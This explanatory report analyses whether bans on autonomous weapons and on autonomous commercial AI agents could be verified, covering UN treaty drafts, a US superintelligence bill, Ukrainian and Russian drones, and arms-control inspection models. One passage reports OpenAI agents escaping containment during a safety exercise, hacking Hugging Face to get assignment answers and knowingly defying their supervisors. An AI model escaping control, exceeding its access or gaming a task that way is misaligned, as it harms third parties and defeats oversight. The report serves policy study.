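# Verifying a ban on autonomy in weapons and in commercial AI agents

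## What would a ban on autonomy have to verify?

An autonomous machine can carry out a task without a person directing each step. Engineers have built weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves, and commercial AI programs that browse the web, write code or make purchases for hours with nobody watching. Both have drawn calls for limits, including some for outright bans. Any ban needs a way to check whether the people bound by it are complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but autonomy is mostly software, and critics of a ban on autonomous weapons conclude that nobody could inspect or count it. The strength of that objection depends on what the ban forbids, because a rule against building a machine requires different evidence from a rule against leaving it unattended.

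### Machines and the people in charge of them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows a draft that diplomats were discussing in July 2024. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the campaign organisation Article 36 welcomed the wording as broadly in line with the scope proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and with the position of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Like an autonomous weapon, a remotely operated one has no crew, but a human operator chooses its targets and orders each attack. A single drone can be either, with the same airframe, camera and explosive charge, depending on its software or the mode the operator picks.

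An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal, such as browsing, running code or buying things. This agent software runs the model repeatedly, gives it tools and sets which of its actions need a person's approval. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face (2025) define agents more abstractly, as software that can make plans suited to the context in environments it cannot fully predict. In their example, someone asks for help with a conference paper, and an ideal agent would break the job down by itself into finding highly cited papers, looking up material on the topic and drafting an outline.

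Both weapons and commercial agents can have a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, as when an officer confirms each strike or a customer clicks to allow each payment. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. If that person falls asleep, the strike or payment still goes ahead, whereas a system with a human in the loop would wait for approval.

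### How much verification is enough

In arms control, verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party keeps its obligations. United Nations bodies use essentially this definition. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) adopts it but warns that computer scientists use the same word for analysing whether a program behaves as expected. A targeting program could pass every test of that kind and still be illegal under a treaty.

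No verification system catches every violation, so negotiators need to decide how much is enough. Mittelsteadt uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if rivals can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Verification can meet this standard and still miss small violations, such as a secret test of a single autonomous drone, which would gain a state little. The hard part is detecting violations in time, because a state whose remotely operated drones lack only the software for autonomy might convert a great many of them before anyone could react.

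Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and resources could find ways to deceive inspectors, and so adds the weaker aim of leaving a would-be cheat unsure of getting away with it. That uncertainty can reduce cheating even when a check cannot guarantee timely detection. For example, random inspections that caught one violation in five would fail Nitze's test but might still deter a government that has a lot to lose from exposure.

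Nitze's standard would have to be adapted for commercial agents. A regulator would face thousands of companies instead of a single "other side", and would have to judge violations by harm to the public instead of military advantage. It would also have to decide whether one badly behaved agent is a significant violation, or only a company running a million of them.

### Cannot, is not set to, did not

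An inspector checking whether a drone or an AI agent is autonomous could be asking what it can do, how it is configured or how it behaves.

Capability is the most ambitious thing to check. The inspector tries to show that the system cannot act autonomously at all, for instance because a drone's firing circuit responds only to a command from a human operator. Mittelsteadt proposes roughly this kind of check, in which inspectors would open up only the part of the weapon that releases munitions and trace where its instructions come from. If the instructions could come from a part that is closed to inspection, the inspectors assume that an AI might be sending them. The weapon passes if they can come only from a human source, whatever software runs its navigation.

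A settings check determines whether a system that could act autonomously has been configured to do so. For example, a drone may carry target-recognition software with its automatic attack mode switched off, or an AI agent may be able to pay invoices by itself but run in software that holds every payment for approval. The result of the check is valid only until someone changes the configuration.

Verifying conduct means establishing what happened on a particular occasion, such as whether a person chose the target of a strike or approved a payment. The inspector needs records for this, and they cover only the past, so a clean record for March is little evidence of compliance in April.

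If a system cannot act autonomously and nobody has altered it, then it is not set to act autonomously and has not done so. A successful capability check would therefore answer the questions about settings and conduct as well. Good conduct does not show that a system lacks the capability. A drone with a working autonomous mode that pilots fly by hand for its whole service life would pass every check on conduct and fail the one on capability. A system can also act in ways its settings were meant to prevent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. An inspector who had checked the set-up beforehand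 would presumably have found containment in place and approved it.

### Where the weapons talks stand

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so one objecting state can block them. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts met formally for thirty days to work on a set of "elements" for a possible agreement, which it adopted on 4 September 2026. The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next.

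The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument, the legal news service Jurist reported. It did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and it put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That choice matters for verification because if the text creates no obligations, there is no compliance to judge.

The main opponents of a treaty mandate were the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which held that existing law already covers these weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico and NPR, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. According to Jurist,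 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft as of 18 December 2025, contains three kinds of rule rather than a ban on autonomous weapons as a class. A verifier would have a different job for each kind.

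One limit is that states must not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Many autonomous weapons would remain legal, so an inspector who established that a weapon was autonomous would still need a legal judgement about what it could lawfully do. States may also keep the minimum quantity of forbidden weapons necessary for training or for developing countermeasures. A state caught with a forbidden system could claim this exception, and the dispute would then be about how many it had and why.

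Among other limits on use, the draft forbids using an autonomous weapon if the attacker cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Verifying compliance with this rule requires evidence from particular attacks and evidence of what commanders knew at the time.

The draft also includes a duty to keep people in charge, which it calls "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously, and ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. These measures do not require human involvement in each strike. They are still the easiest part of the text to check, because an inspector could in principle read a time limit or a cap on the number of attacks from a weapon's settings.

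The draft has each state check itself and provides for no outside inspector. Each state reviews the legality of its own weapons, and reviews them again if it significantly modifies their targeting functions. States may voluntarily exchange their review practices, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrecy. Each must have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law.

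Later versions seem to have changed little in this respect. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a draft from July 2026 that also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability, roughly the ability to reconstruct how a system came to act as it did, could produce the records that a check on conduct needs, but the weapon's owner would still hold them. The ICRC itself asked for two additions, neither of which concerns verification: a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

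The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, presenting the final text to delegates a week after its adoption. His outline covered a definition, prohibitions, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but not verification. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia said that each state should decide the forms and methods of human control, which would leave inspectors without a common standard even if states admitted them. Turkey had gone further on the experts' last day, when its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript of that session, that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training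 data.

At that session the chair, In den Bosch, also put on record that an autonomous weapon is defined by its capability, and that the experts had considered and rejected proposals to define it by its purpose or primary function. A verifier would therefore have to count a drone that can select and attack targets by itself, even if its makers designed it for remote operation and its pilots always use it that way. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that receives only a class of targets and identifies the objects in that class itself is autonomous.

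Applying the definition therefore requires checking what a system can do, while much of the text regulates how systems are used. The December draft refers to a system that "can" identify, select and engage a target, but does not settle whether this includes a drone that would need a software update to do so.

### What has been proposed for civilian agents

Mitchell and colleagues make the most direct case against autonomy in commercial AI. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, that safety is the most serious concern, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They rank agents on a five-level scale by how much the AI model controls the program's flow.

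| Level | What the model determines | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The human |
| Router | Which path the program takes | The human over how functions run, the system over when |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | The human over what functions run, the system over how |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and the next step | The human over which functions exist, the system over the rest |
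| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The system |

The proposal would ban only the systems in the bottom row. Its term "fully autonomous" is narrower than "autonomous" in the weapons talks, where a system counts as autonomous if no human acts after activation. A multi-step agent that books travel all night with nobody watching, using only the tools its developer supplied, is autonomous by the weapons standard, but the proposal would permit it. Mitchell and colleagues think such semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risks and benefits, depending on the task and on how people are involved.

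The boundary is less sharp than it looks in the table. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues describe the agents to avoid as those able to write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but the scale omits this qualification. A coding assistant that writes a script and runs it inside a sealed-off test environment is therefore fully autonomous by the scale, but probably not by the text. To apply the text's definition, an inspector would have to examine the constraints, which are mostly settings in the agent software.

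The paper also illustrates each level with a line or so of program code. The same model can be at any level, depending on the program somebody wraps around it, and this complicates a ban on building. A company or a private user may therefore be able to "develop" a fully autonomous agent in an afternoon, using a model that already exists.

The other proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress that has not become law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, at first without its full text, as Axios noted. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. A system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone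 could easily modify it to do so. So does a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules. Companies that break the prohibitions would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to twenty years in prison.

This ban covers building as well as deploying, and building is harder to check. Anyone can test a product on sale, but only the company training a model can see it during training, unless the law gives someone else access. The bill's phrase about easy modification addresses a gap in the weapons definition by also forbidding systems that fall just short of the banned capability if the last step is easy. Inspectors must therefore judge whether a system could easily gain that capability, which is harder than judging whether it already has it.

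The bill is only loosely a ban on autonomy. It would outlaw a system that outperformed people at almost everything, even if the system only answered questions, but it would allow a mediocre agent to trade on somebody's account for a week. The bill comes closest to addressing autonomy when it deals with shutdown, and the sponsors' descriptions of that part differ. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office that the bill would outlaw systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. In the summary, the new agency supervises the removal of such abilities, which suggests that a developer could keep the system once they were gone. The summary also contains no general duty to have a person approve or supervise what an AI system does.

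The bill provides for more checking than the weapons text does. The agency would monitor the most advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life, so the checking would not be left to developers alone. The summary does not describe how the agency would do this, and it mentions no inspections, access to code or record-keeping requirements for companies. For the rest of the world, the bill relies on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

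## Why is autonomy said to be impossible to inspect or count?

Some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons agree with its critics that inspectors could not tell which weapons are autonomous. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) outlined a treaty for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But they called it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a ban and also saw no feasible technical way for states to show one another whether a particular weapon is autonomous.

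Their reasoning, combined with later versions of it, gives an argument in five steps:

1. A ban would allow the same physical weapon as long as a human controls it.
2. Only code, or a setting, separates the permitted mode from the forbidden one.
3. The owner can change the code soon after the inspectors leave.
4. Armed forces would not let foreigners read the code, and the trained neural networks in it are hard to interpret.
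5. So no inspection in advance can show that a weapon lacks autonomy.

Secrecy and later software changes are separate obstacles to inspection, and a reply to this objection has to deal with both. Altmann writes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that even if a state let inspectors read the control program and they found nothing wrong, the state could quickly upload a modified version that attacks autonomously.

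### The same airframe with and without a pilot

Negotiators could make inspection much easier by banning remotely operated weapons too. Gubrud and Altmann thought that a complete ban on armed vehicles without crews would be straightforward to verify, because inspectors can usually see that a vehicle has no room for a crew. Altmann adds that inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and the points under a wing where weapons attach. He considers such a ban the best option for both security and verification, but thinks it comes too late, because about 40 countries own armed uncrewed aircraft and will not give them up any time soon.

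If remotely operated weapons stay legal, inspectors have no separate class of object to count. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, contrasts autonomy with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which relied on defining and counting types of military hardware. He argues that almost any weapon can have autonomous functions, and that nobody can tell from the outside how much it depends on human input. Some of the components may be outside the weapon, because modern forces spread sensors, computers and launchers over many places. Wallach (2017), in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describes lethal autonomy as a set of features that designers can add to many weapons, not as a weapon system in its own right.

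The chair of the United Nations weapons talks defined autonomy by capability, so a drone with autonomous software would count as autonomous even with its autonomous mode switched off. Inspectors would still have to find out which drones carry the software, because a drone without it could be otherwise identical.

### Guidance modules on Ukrainian drones

In 2013, the idea that a software change could make a weapon autonomous was largely a forecast. Gubrud and Altmann considered semi-autonomous weapons that find, track and rank targets by themselves but wait for a human's signal. They wrote that making one autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They expected that armed vehicles with good sensors and general-purpose computers might eventually need only new software.

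Manufacturers now sell much of the necessary equipment in bulk. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, often straight into the target. Jamming tends to cut the connection shortly before impact. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that addresses this problem, the Kolibri 10 Advance, which carries the TFL-1 guidance module made by the company The Fourth Law. The pilot marks a target up to 1,000 metres away, which may be a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. The drone then locks on and completes the attack by itself, even if it loses contact with the pilot.

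The Kolibri drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still finds and chooses the target. The same is true of most Ukrainian systems, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. AI helps them navigate, recognise targets and track them, but they typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target on their own. The Kolibri already has a camera, a computer, and software that can follow a moving vehicle and fly into it, but it lacks the ability to look for a target and commit to attacking it.

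The modules are cheap and easy to fit. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that a TFL-1 costs $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the cost of a typical FPV drone, and lists three modes: manual tracking, AI targeting, and an enhanced neural-network mode for armoured targets. The module fits any FPV drone and can be updated over the air, according to Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*. DroneXL, citing the news site The Defender, reports that Ukrainian assembly lines produce tens of thousands of drones with the company's modules every month.

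Other suppliers work on a similar scale. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that deliveries of 50,000 drones with a different guidance system, Auterion's Skynode S, began in July 2026. An Auterion representative said the system turns a manually flown drone into a "software defined weapon".

The Fourth Law plans to progress from terminal guidance, meaning control of the final approach, to autonomous search and destroy, DroneXL reports. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, lists navigation without satellites, autonomous take-off and landing, and swarming among the later stages. In October 2025, DroneXL reported that Ukraine's policy was to leave the choice of targets for long-range strikes to people, because those drones spend hours over civilian areas.

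The modules already in service may not be able to run the later stages. Searching a landscape for a target probably takes more computing power than following one that a pilot has marked, so a drone might need a new circuit board as well as new code. The premise that only code separates the two modes is therefore true of drones that already carry a powerful enough computer, but it has not been shown for every drone with a $70 module. It will become true of more drones as computing gets cheaper.

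### What missing parts can prove

Hardware can sometimes indicate whether a weapon acted autonomously. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, accepts that autonomy may be only a setting on a remotely operated weapon, but proposes that investigators check which parts captured and crashed drones lack. A drone that cannot receive remote input very probably operated autonomously, while one without a chip designed for AI very probably cannot operate that way. Finding such a chip is much weaker evidence of autonomy, because many drones use one but leave the decision to attack to a human.

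Ukrainian specialists have examined Russian drones in this way, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes two cases. Intercepted V2U attack drones lacked the communication components an operator would need to control them, but had enough computing power to run AI software for perception and decisions. CSIS concluded from this and the drone's behaviour in battle that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon. The Orion, a larger reconnaissance and strike drone, lacked the advanced onboard computing that such software typically needs. CSIS judged it to be a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated assistance, although its maker had advertised much more.

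| Control link | Computer able to run AI software | What an inspector could conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Probably remotely operated, until someone adds a computer | Orion, as CSIS describes it |
| Absent | Present | Probably autonomous | V2U, as CSIS describes it |
| Present | Present | Could be either | Kolibri 10 Advance |

Drones with both an onboard computer and a link to a pilot are hard to classify, and Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of them with its new guidance modules. The drone needs the computer for terminal guidance, and the pilot needs the link to choose the target. An inspector who finds both can't tell from them whether the pilot or the software chooses the target.

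Even the V2U is less clear than the table suggests. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and United24 Media reports that operators can use this connection to fly the drone manually. Different batches may have had different equipment, or analysts may disagree about what the modem is for. A manual mode would not make the V2U less autonomous by the chair's definition. Ukrainian military intelligence, which Hubina (2025) quotes in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, calls the ability to search for and select targets autonomously the drone's key feature. But if the drone has a working link, investigators can't use the lack of one as proof of autonomy and have to rely on its software and behaviour.

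A treaty would also change what manufacturers build. If inspectors treated a missing control link as evidence of a violation, a state that wanted to cheat could install a cheap receiver and never use it.

A missing AI chip is harder to fake, but it does not rule out every kind of autonomy. Sauer's main example of an existing autonomous weapon is Israel's Harpy, which waits over an area and attacks radar signatures without human supervision. Homing on a radar signal presumably does not require the kind of chip that recognises tanks in video. Someone could also attach an AI module later. That takes more work than a software update, since the owner has to buy and install thousands of parts. But purchase records would not reveal much, because most of the 705 AI-relevant components that CSIS identified in Russian drones were ordinary commercial electronics.

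### After the inspectors leave

The owner of a drone could remove an autonomous mode before an inspection or add one afterwards. Wallach pointed out that the difference between an autonomous weapon and a non-autonomous one might be a few lines of code or a switch. Over-the-air updates make the change easier because the drones don't have to return to a workshop. Unless a technical safeguard keeps a weapon running the software that inspectors saw, a clean result may be out of date within hours.

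However, writing the code is not enough to produce a working weapon. Gubrud and Altmann argued that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would probably need extensive development and testing under full autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide. Their argument is most convincing for a complex system, such as a swarm designed to attack warships, because a commander who had never seen it work would be taking a large risk by uploading the software on the first day of a war.

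The argument is less convincing for small attack drones. A manufacturer can legally test most of the necessary functions, including tracking, locking on and the final approach, as part of terminal guidance. Only the search for a target and the decision to attack would still need testing, and those test flights might look like any others to an outside observer. Simple autonomous weapons also take little expertise to build. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

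Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence first spotted the V2U at a public event in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024. The drone's first known use in combat followed in February 2025, and Ukraine published its findings that June. A photograph of the airframe could not establish what the software did, and the technical evidence came from drones that Ukraine intercepted.

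Outsiders may discover a large autonomous weapons programme through its testing. They cannot learn from the tests which drones have received the autonomous capability, and they may get little warning if a legal weapon needs only a small final change to become a banned one.

### Reading the code

NSCAI argued that verification would require giving foreign inspectors short-notice access to the code inside weapons, and that states would refuse because this would endanger the security of their systems. The concern is reasonable, because someone who knew how a drone resists jamming could design a better jammer, and someone who knew what its cameras are meant to detect could disguise a vehicle. At the weapons talks, Turkey opposed sharing source code, which fits the commission's prediction.

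Modern target recognition uses neural networks, which contain large sets of numbers that a computer has adjusted during training. An inspector with access to the network could read every number and still be unable to work out what it will do in a new situation. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) ask how anyone could verify decision-making systems whose algorithms meet no internationally agreed standard of explainability or predictability.

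For a ban on autonomy, though, inspectors may not need to understand the network. A network that recognises tanks can serve a remotely operated weapon, by highlighting them on the pilot's screen, or an autonomous one, by sending their positions to the flight controls. Inspectors need to know whether the network's output can start an attack without a human command, and this often depends on ordinary program code that a person can read. The difficulty of interpreting neural networks is therefore a weaker objection than secrecy. It matters more for rules that require a weapon's effects to be predictable, because an inspector would then need to know how well the network distinguishes a tank from a tractor.

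Inspectors might also reduce the secrecy problem by examining only a small part of the weapon. Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting just the part that releases munitions, but this suits aircraft that drop bombs better than drones that crash into their targets. In an FPV drone, the steering system carries out the attack. The pilot may also have to arm the warhead before the link fails, so a human command to arm it would not show that a human had chosen the target.

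### Why counting drones does not help

Arms inspectors usually examine only a sample and rely on the chance that it will include a violation. Sampling works for missiles but fails for software, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a state owns N drones and has secretly converted d of them into autonomous weapons. Inspectors examine n drones at random. Let p be the chance that examining a converted drone exposes it. Each examination then has a chance of p·d/N of finding a violation, because the inspectors must both pick a converted drone and recognise it. The chance of catching the state at least once is approximately:

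P = 1 − (1 − p·d/N)^n

Suppose a state has converted 50 of its 500 drones, and inspectors examine 40 of the 500. If conversion is plainly visible, p is 1 and P, the chance of finding at least one converted drone, is about 98%. If an examination exposes a converted drone only one time in fifty, p is 0.02 and P falls to about 8%, even though the inspectors examine just as many drones.

Doing more inspections does little to make up for inspections that usually miss violations. If the inspectors examined all 500 drones once, the state would still have about a 36% chance of escaping detection, because each of its 50 violations would have a 98% chance of going unnoticed. That figure is right only if the inspectors' mistakes are unrelated, and the real chance is probably higher. A state would probably hide the software in the same way on every converted drone, so inspectors who missed it on the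 first would be likely to miss it on the rest.

Software updates cause a different problem. If the state removes the autonomous mode from its drones before the visit, d and P are both zero during the visit, however skilled the inspectors are. A week later, another update could raise d to 500. Counting the drones doesn't verify the ban, because it establishes only N, the size of the fleet, and the ban limits d. A count would be useful if a treaty capped the total number of armed drones.

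Persi Paoli and colleagues similarly write that inventory checks and other forms of accounting work for physical items, while checks on intangible technologies have to rely more on risk assessment and statistically meaningful spot checks. The same formula applies to spot checks, though, so they are of little use if p is close to zero.

The formula also gives some grounds for hope, because p does not have to be close to 1. If an examination exposed a converted drone three times in ten, 40 examinations of the invented fleet would have about a 70% chance of catching the state, which might be enough for deterrence. NSCAI's standard is stricter, requiring a demonstration that a specific weapon is or is not autonomous. But a better test would help only if the forbidden software were still on the drones when the inspectors arrived.

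### Signs of autonomy in battle

Observers can learn more once a weapon is in use, when its speed is one possible sign of autonomy. Altmann notes that remote control can involve seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of human thought, while a machine can respond in a fraction of a second. A weapon that repeatedly attacks new targets faster than any operator could react is probably choosing them itself.

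The size of an attack can also suggest autonomy. If hundreds of drones split into groups that respond separately to events, the attacker would need an implausible number of operators to direct them all. Kallenborn cautions that many drones can also follow routes programmed in advance, which few advocates of arms control object to. Observers should therefore look for drones that adapt to what happens around them.

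Terminal guidance weakens this test. A pilot who can stop controlling a drone after marking its target can start on the next one, so fewer people can direct more drones without breaking the rule. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted a more ambitious system in which an operator designates targets and software divides the work among the aircraft. Its planned Grom drone would manage up to ten smaller ones. CSIS found no evidence that Russia had fielded such a swarm. If Russia did field one, a high ratio of drones to operators would not by itself show that a machine had chosen the targets.

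Experts can also disagree about a single attack. The makers of Russia's Lancet drone say it has hit fast-moving targets, including Ukrainian naval drones, and reported upgrades suggest that AI guides the final approach. CSIS reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied the available footage doubted that AI was guiding the drone, because the flight path looked more like that of a drone under human control. Yet a Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature called "Ira" can take over near the target. The two accounts may concern different attacks, since the operator can choose whether to switch the feature on, so video of one strike is weak evidence about what the drone can do in the next.

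Wreckage can provide firmer evidence. Both Russia and Ukraine have fielded more than a million drones, and Kallenborn sees their heavy losses as an opportunity for investigators, who can recover flight logs, images, video and hardware. Investigators may also have intercepted orders, or military training and doctrine that refer to autonomous attacks. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators know less about the normal components and software of these drones than about those of commercial models.

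A drone's wreckage usually ends up with the enemy, who has a reason to accuse the side that launched it. Much of the public evidence about the V2U comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, and Long War Journal qualifies its own account with "if these reports are true". A treaty body would want to examine the drones itself, but in peacetime there would be few to examine.

### Possession and use

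The conclusion that no advance inspection can show the absence of autonomy holds up well for drones with both a control link and a capable computer, but it is too broad as a claim about all weapons. If inspectors find no suitable computer in an aircraft like the Orion, they have good evidence that it cannot currently pick out targets in video, although they would need some way to know if the owner later installed such a computer.

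NSCAI also concluded that nobody could verify compliance with a ban. That follows only if verification has to establish what a weapon can do before anyone uses it. Altmann and Kallenborn agree that this is impossible for many weapons, and both propose investigating attacks afterwards instead. Even if an update later changes how a drone behaves, it doesn't change who chose the target in a past attack. NSCAI itself recommended research into weapons that keep authenticated records of their operation, which inspectors could check if they suspected a violation.

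The objection therefore does the most damage to a ban on possessing autonomous weapons and the least to a rule that a human must decide on each attack. A state could break a possession ban by keeping an autonomous mode in reserve for a major war, and investigators would have no attack to examine until that war began.

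## How have other dual-use technologies been verified?

A dual-use technology has both permitted and prohibited uses, and almost every weapon technology has some civilian counterpart. States have still agreed to limit nuclear material, long-range rockets, warships and combat aircraft, so dual use alone does not make verification impossible. Negotiations have run into trouble when inspectors needed close access to recognise a violation, and when that access would have exposed too many other secrets.

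### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but the same monitoring may help the other side win a war. An inspector who checks that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack it.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. In each period, a secret effort to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. S is the benefit that the deal creates for the two sides together, compared with the outcome after it breaks down. G is what the new weapons would be worth to the arming state, compared with that same outcome. A factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. A deal can deter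 secret cheating only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the expected gain from cheating, and the left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose. S is the largest reward the rival could offer for compliance. The cheat loses S if monitors catch the effort before it succeeds, and also if it succeeds, because the new weapons then become known.

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must expose about a third of the efforts that have not yet succeeded. If the chance rises to 20%, it must expose nearly nine in ten. This is a problem for a ban on autonomy, because loading new software onto existing drones could be a quick and dependable way to arm.

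Monitoring also has an upper limit, because if it reveals too much, the rival does better by attacking or building its own weapons than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring both deters cheating and is safe to allow. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing useful in a war, some level of it would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. They assume that full access can make detection certain, which is doubtful for software because the owner can update it later.

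Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its construction. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to making bombers, so verifying a limit on aircraft would have required inspecting the factories. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how far its stocks of war material had run down.

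A state that refuses inspectors may be hiding something other than a violation. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons programmes. Other states could just as easily misread a government that will not show the code in its drones.

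### Two dimensions of dual use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make this trade-off worst, rating each as high or low on distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the prohibited use of a technology from the permitted one. Vaynman and Volpe apply it to military and civilian uses and look at four attributes:

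- physical properties, such as a warship's armour and heavy guns;
- development, meaning whether the military version needs different equipment and production methods;
- doctrine and deployment, such as putting missiles in underground silos while space rockets stand on open launch pads;
- the speed with which an owner could convert a civilian version into a weapon.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. Its attributes are pervasiveness, meaning the range and depth of the technology's uses, and marginal cost, because cheap technologies spread. Integration affects how much an inspector would learn beyond whether a country is complying. A visit to a drone factory could reveal how a country makes many other military and commercial products, while a visit to a uranium enrichment plant reveals little about the country's tanks.

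Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They rated each on two dimensions, which sorts the technologies into four groups, and they make a separate prediction about arms control for each group. Some technologies changed groups over time, so the data contain 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Prediction | Episodes | What happened |
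|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects | 2 | Limits on long-range missiles from the 1970s and on weapons in orbit in the 1960s |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Detection is difficult, but states can tolerate close inspection | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but none on early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Inspection is risky, but states need less of it | 16 | Limits in many cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, with restricted inspections or none |
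| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Worst prospects | 5 | No agreement on cyber weapons, motor vehicles or later space technology, no new one on drones after 2006, and a biological weapons ban without verification |

They call the last group a "dead zone". Drones entered it in 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence. Before then, large armed drones such as the American Predator had no real civilian equivalent. In 1987, states had agreed to limit exports of drones above a certain range and payload. Later, the same small drone could help with disaster relief or, after a few modifications, drop munitions. By 2012 the export regime covered only 7% of drone systems. Cyber weapons have a similar problem, because security firms use comparable tools to test their clients' networks. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban in 1996,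 but no binding limits followed.

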